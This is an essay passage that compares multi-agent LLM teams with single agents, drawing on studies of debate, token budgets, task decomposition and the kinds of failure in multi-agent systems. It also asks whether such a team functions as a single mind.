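The teams outperform the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for real reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, debate almost matches the single agent, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as a debating team on the harder set of questions, scoring 45.8 percent against 42.8. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's software doesn't control the token budget exactly, so the comparison is more reliable for the two open models.

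Their formula explains why the single agent usually wins, but it assumes an ideal reader who uses all the information in *C*, which real models don't do. Someone who tells you that 8,051 is 83 × 97 adds no information to the number itself, but she saves you the work of factoring it. Tran and Kiela therefore predicted that teams would catch up if the single agent had trouble using its context. They tested this by damaging the context that one model received, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30 percent of it with random tokens, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70 percent the workers in sequence were clearly better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't produce a reversal.

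### Where teams win

Tasks that divide naturally into parts favour teams more strongly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six kinds of practical work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. In an *independent* team, the members never communicate and the system joins their results together. A *centralised* team has a lead agent, a *decentralised* team lets every member talk to every other, and a *hybrid* team has a lead agent and some direct contact between members.

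| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% |

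The last column gives the change relative to the single agent's score. Across all tasks and designs, teams scored 0.3 percent worse on average, but the results ranged from 70 percent worse to 81 percent better.

The transcripts suggest why. In the financial task, three workers can separately study regulatory news, the company's filings and its operations, and a lead agent can then combine their findings. A single agent that did these jobs in turn didn't look widely enough. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on the grid and crafts the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, though only the crafting needed doing separately, and used up its budget on messages. Extra agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could do about 45 percent of the tasks.

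This study equalised budgets by giving every system the same maximum number of steps, but the teams still used many more tokens than the single agent. Independent teams used 58 percent more, centralised ones 285 percent more and hybrids 515 percent more. The centralised team's success in finance may therefore be partly due to extra computing, though no team outperformed the single agent in Minecraft despite using more tokens. The small differences mean little, because Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each model only 20 of the software repairs. The gap between 52.2 and 51.1 percent comes to fewer than two tasks out of 160.

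Teams also have an advantage when the material doesn't fit in one context window. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's own test of research questions, but that such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. But splitting the evidence among agents isn't enough by itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave the agents in a debate different pieces of the evidence for a question with four possible answers, so they could find the answer only by pooling them. They did worse than guessing, and worse than when he replaced their messages with ones that didn't match the question.

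### How teams fail

In a larger study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined failures in seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they found that the gains over single agents were often minimal and sorted the failures into fourteen types. About 42 percent of failures came from design flaws, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 percent came from misalignment between agents, such as when one agent didn't pass on part of the context or two agents made conflicting assumptions. The rest came from poor checking of results. Better prompts didn't fix these problems, which needed deeper changes to the systems.

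These percentages are rough because one failure can have several causes, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes about its own classification. Only the second group bears directly on whether the agents form a single mind. A vague job description would also defeat a single agent, but we would expect two agents to hold conflicting assumptions if their minds are separate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also cites findings that pressure to agree can make a debating team drop a correct minority view, and that single agents with the same tools and documents often match or beat teams at much lower cost.

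### Performance and unity

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to measure what collaboration contributes by the ratio

Γ = Φ_M ÷ Φ_S

where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can do with the same resources. They take a value above 1 to mean that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. For debate in Tran and Kiela's experiment at 10,000 tokens, the ratio is 42.0 ÷ 42.6, or about 0.99.

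This is a sensible way to decide whether a team is worth using, but it is weak evidence about whether the team is one agent. Four movers can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, and nobody thinks this makes them a single agent. The ratio also changes with the task, even when the lines of communication stay the same. The centralised team of Kim, Gu and colleagues did 81 percent better than a single agent in finance and 50 percent worse in Minecraft. Cutting the corpus callosum leaves a patient's IQ unchanged, so even a drastic change in how the parts of a mind connect may not show up in a score.

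Individual mistakes are more informative than scores. With one Gemini model, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that Tran and Kiela's sequential team got wrong. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the team's working, but the agent that wrote the final reply didn't use it, much as a split-brain patient may draw an object she can't name. But the single agent made the same kind of mistake on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right, so one network can also fail to use what it has found.

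Researchers could learn more by changing what one agent knows and seeing which other agents respond. Gurnee and colleagues did this inside a single model when they swapped France for China. Zhang and Emu did something similar for one link between two agents by altering messages. To test a whole team, an engineer could change the destination in one worker's notes on a trip from Lisbon to Oslo. If the hotel search, the budget and the packing list all changed to match, the team would be sharing that fact much as a single model does. A hotel in Oslo and a suggestion to pack for the beach would show that the team wasn't sharing it that way.
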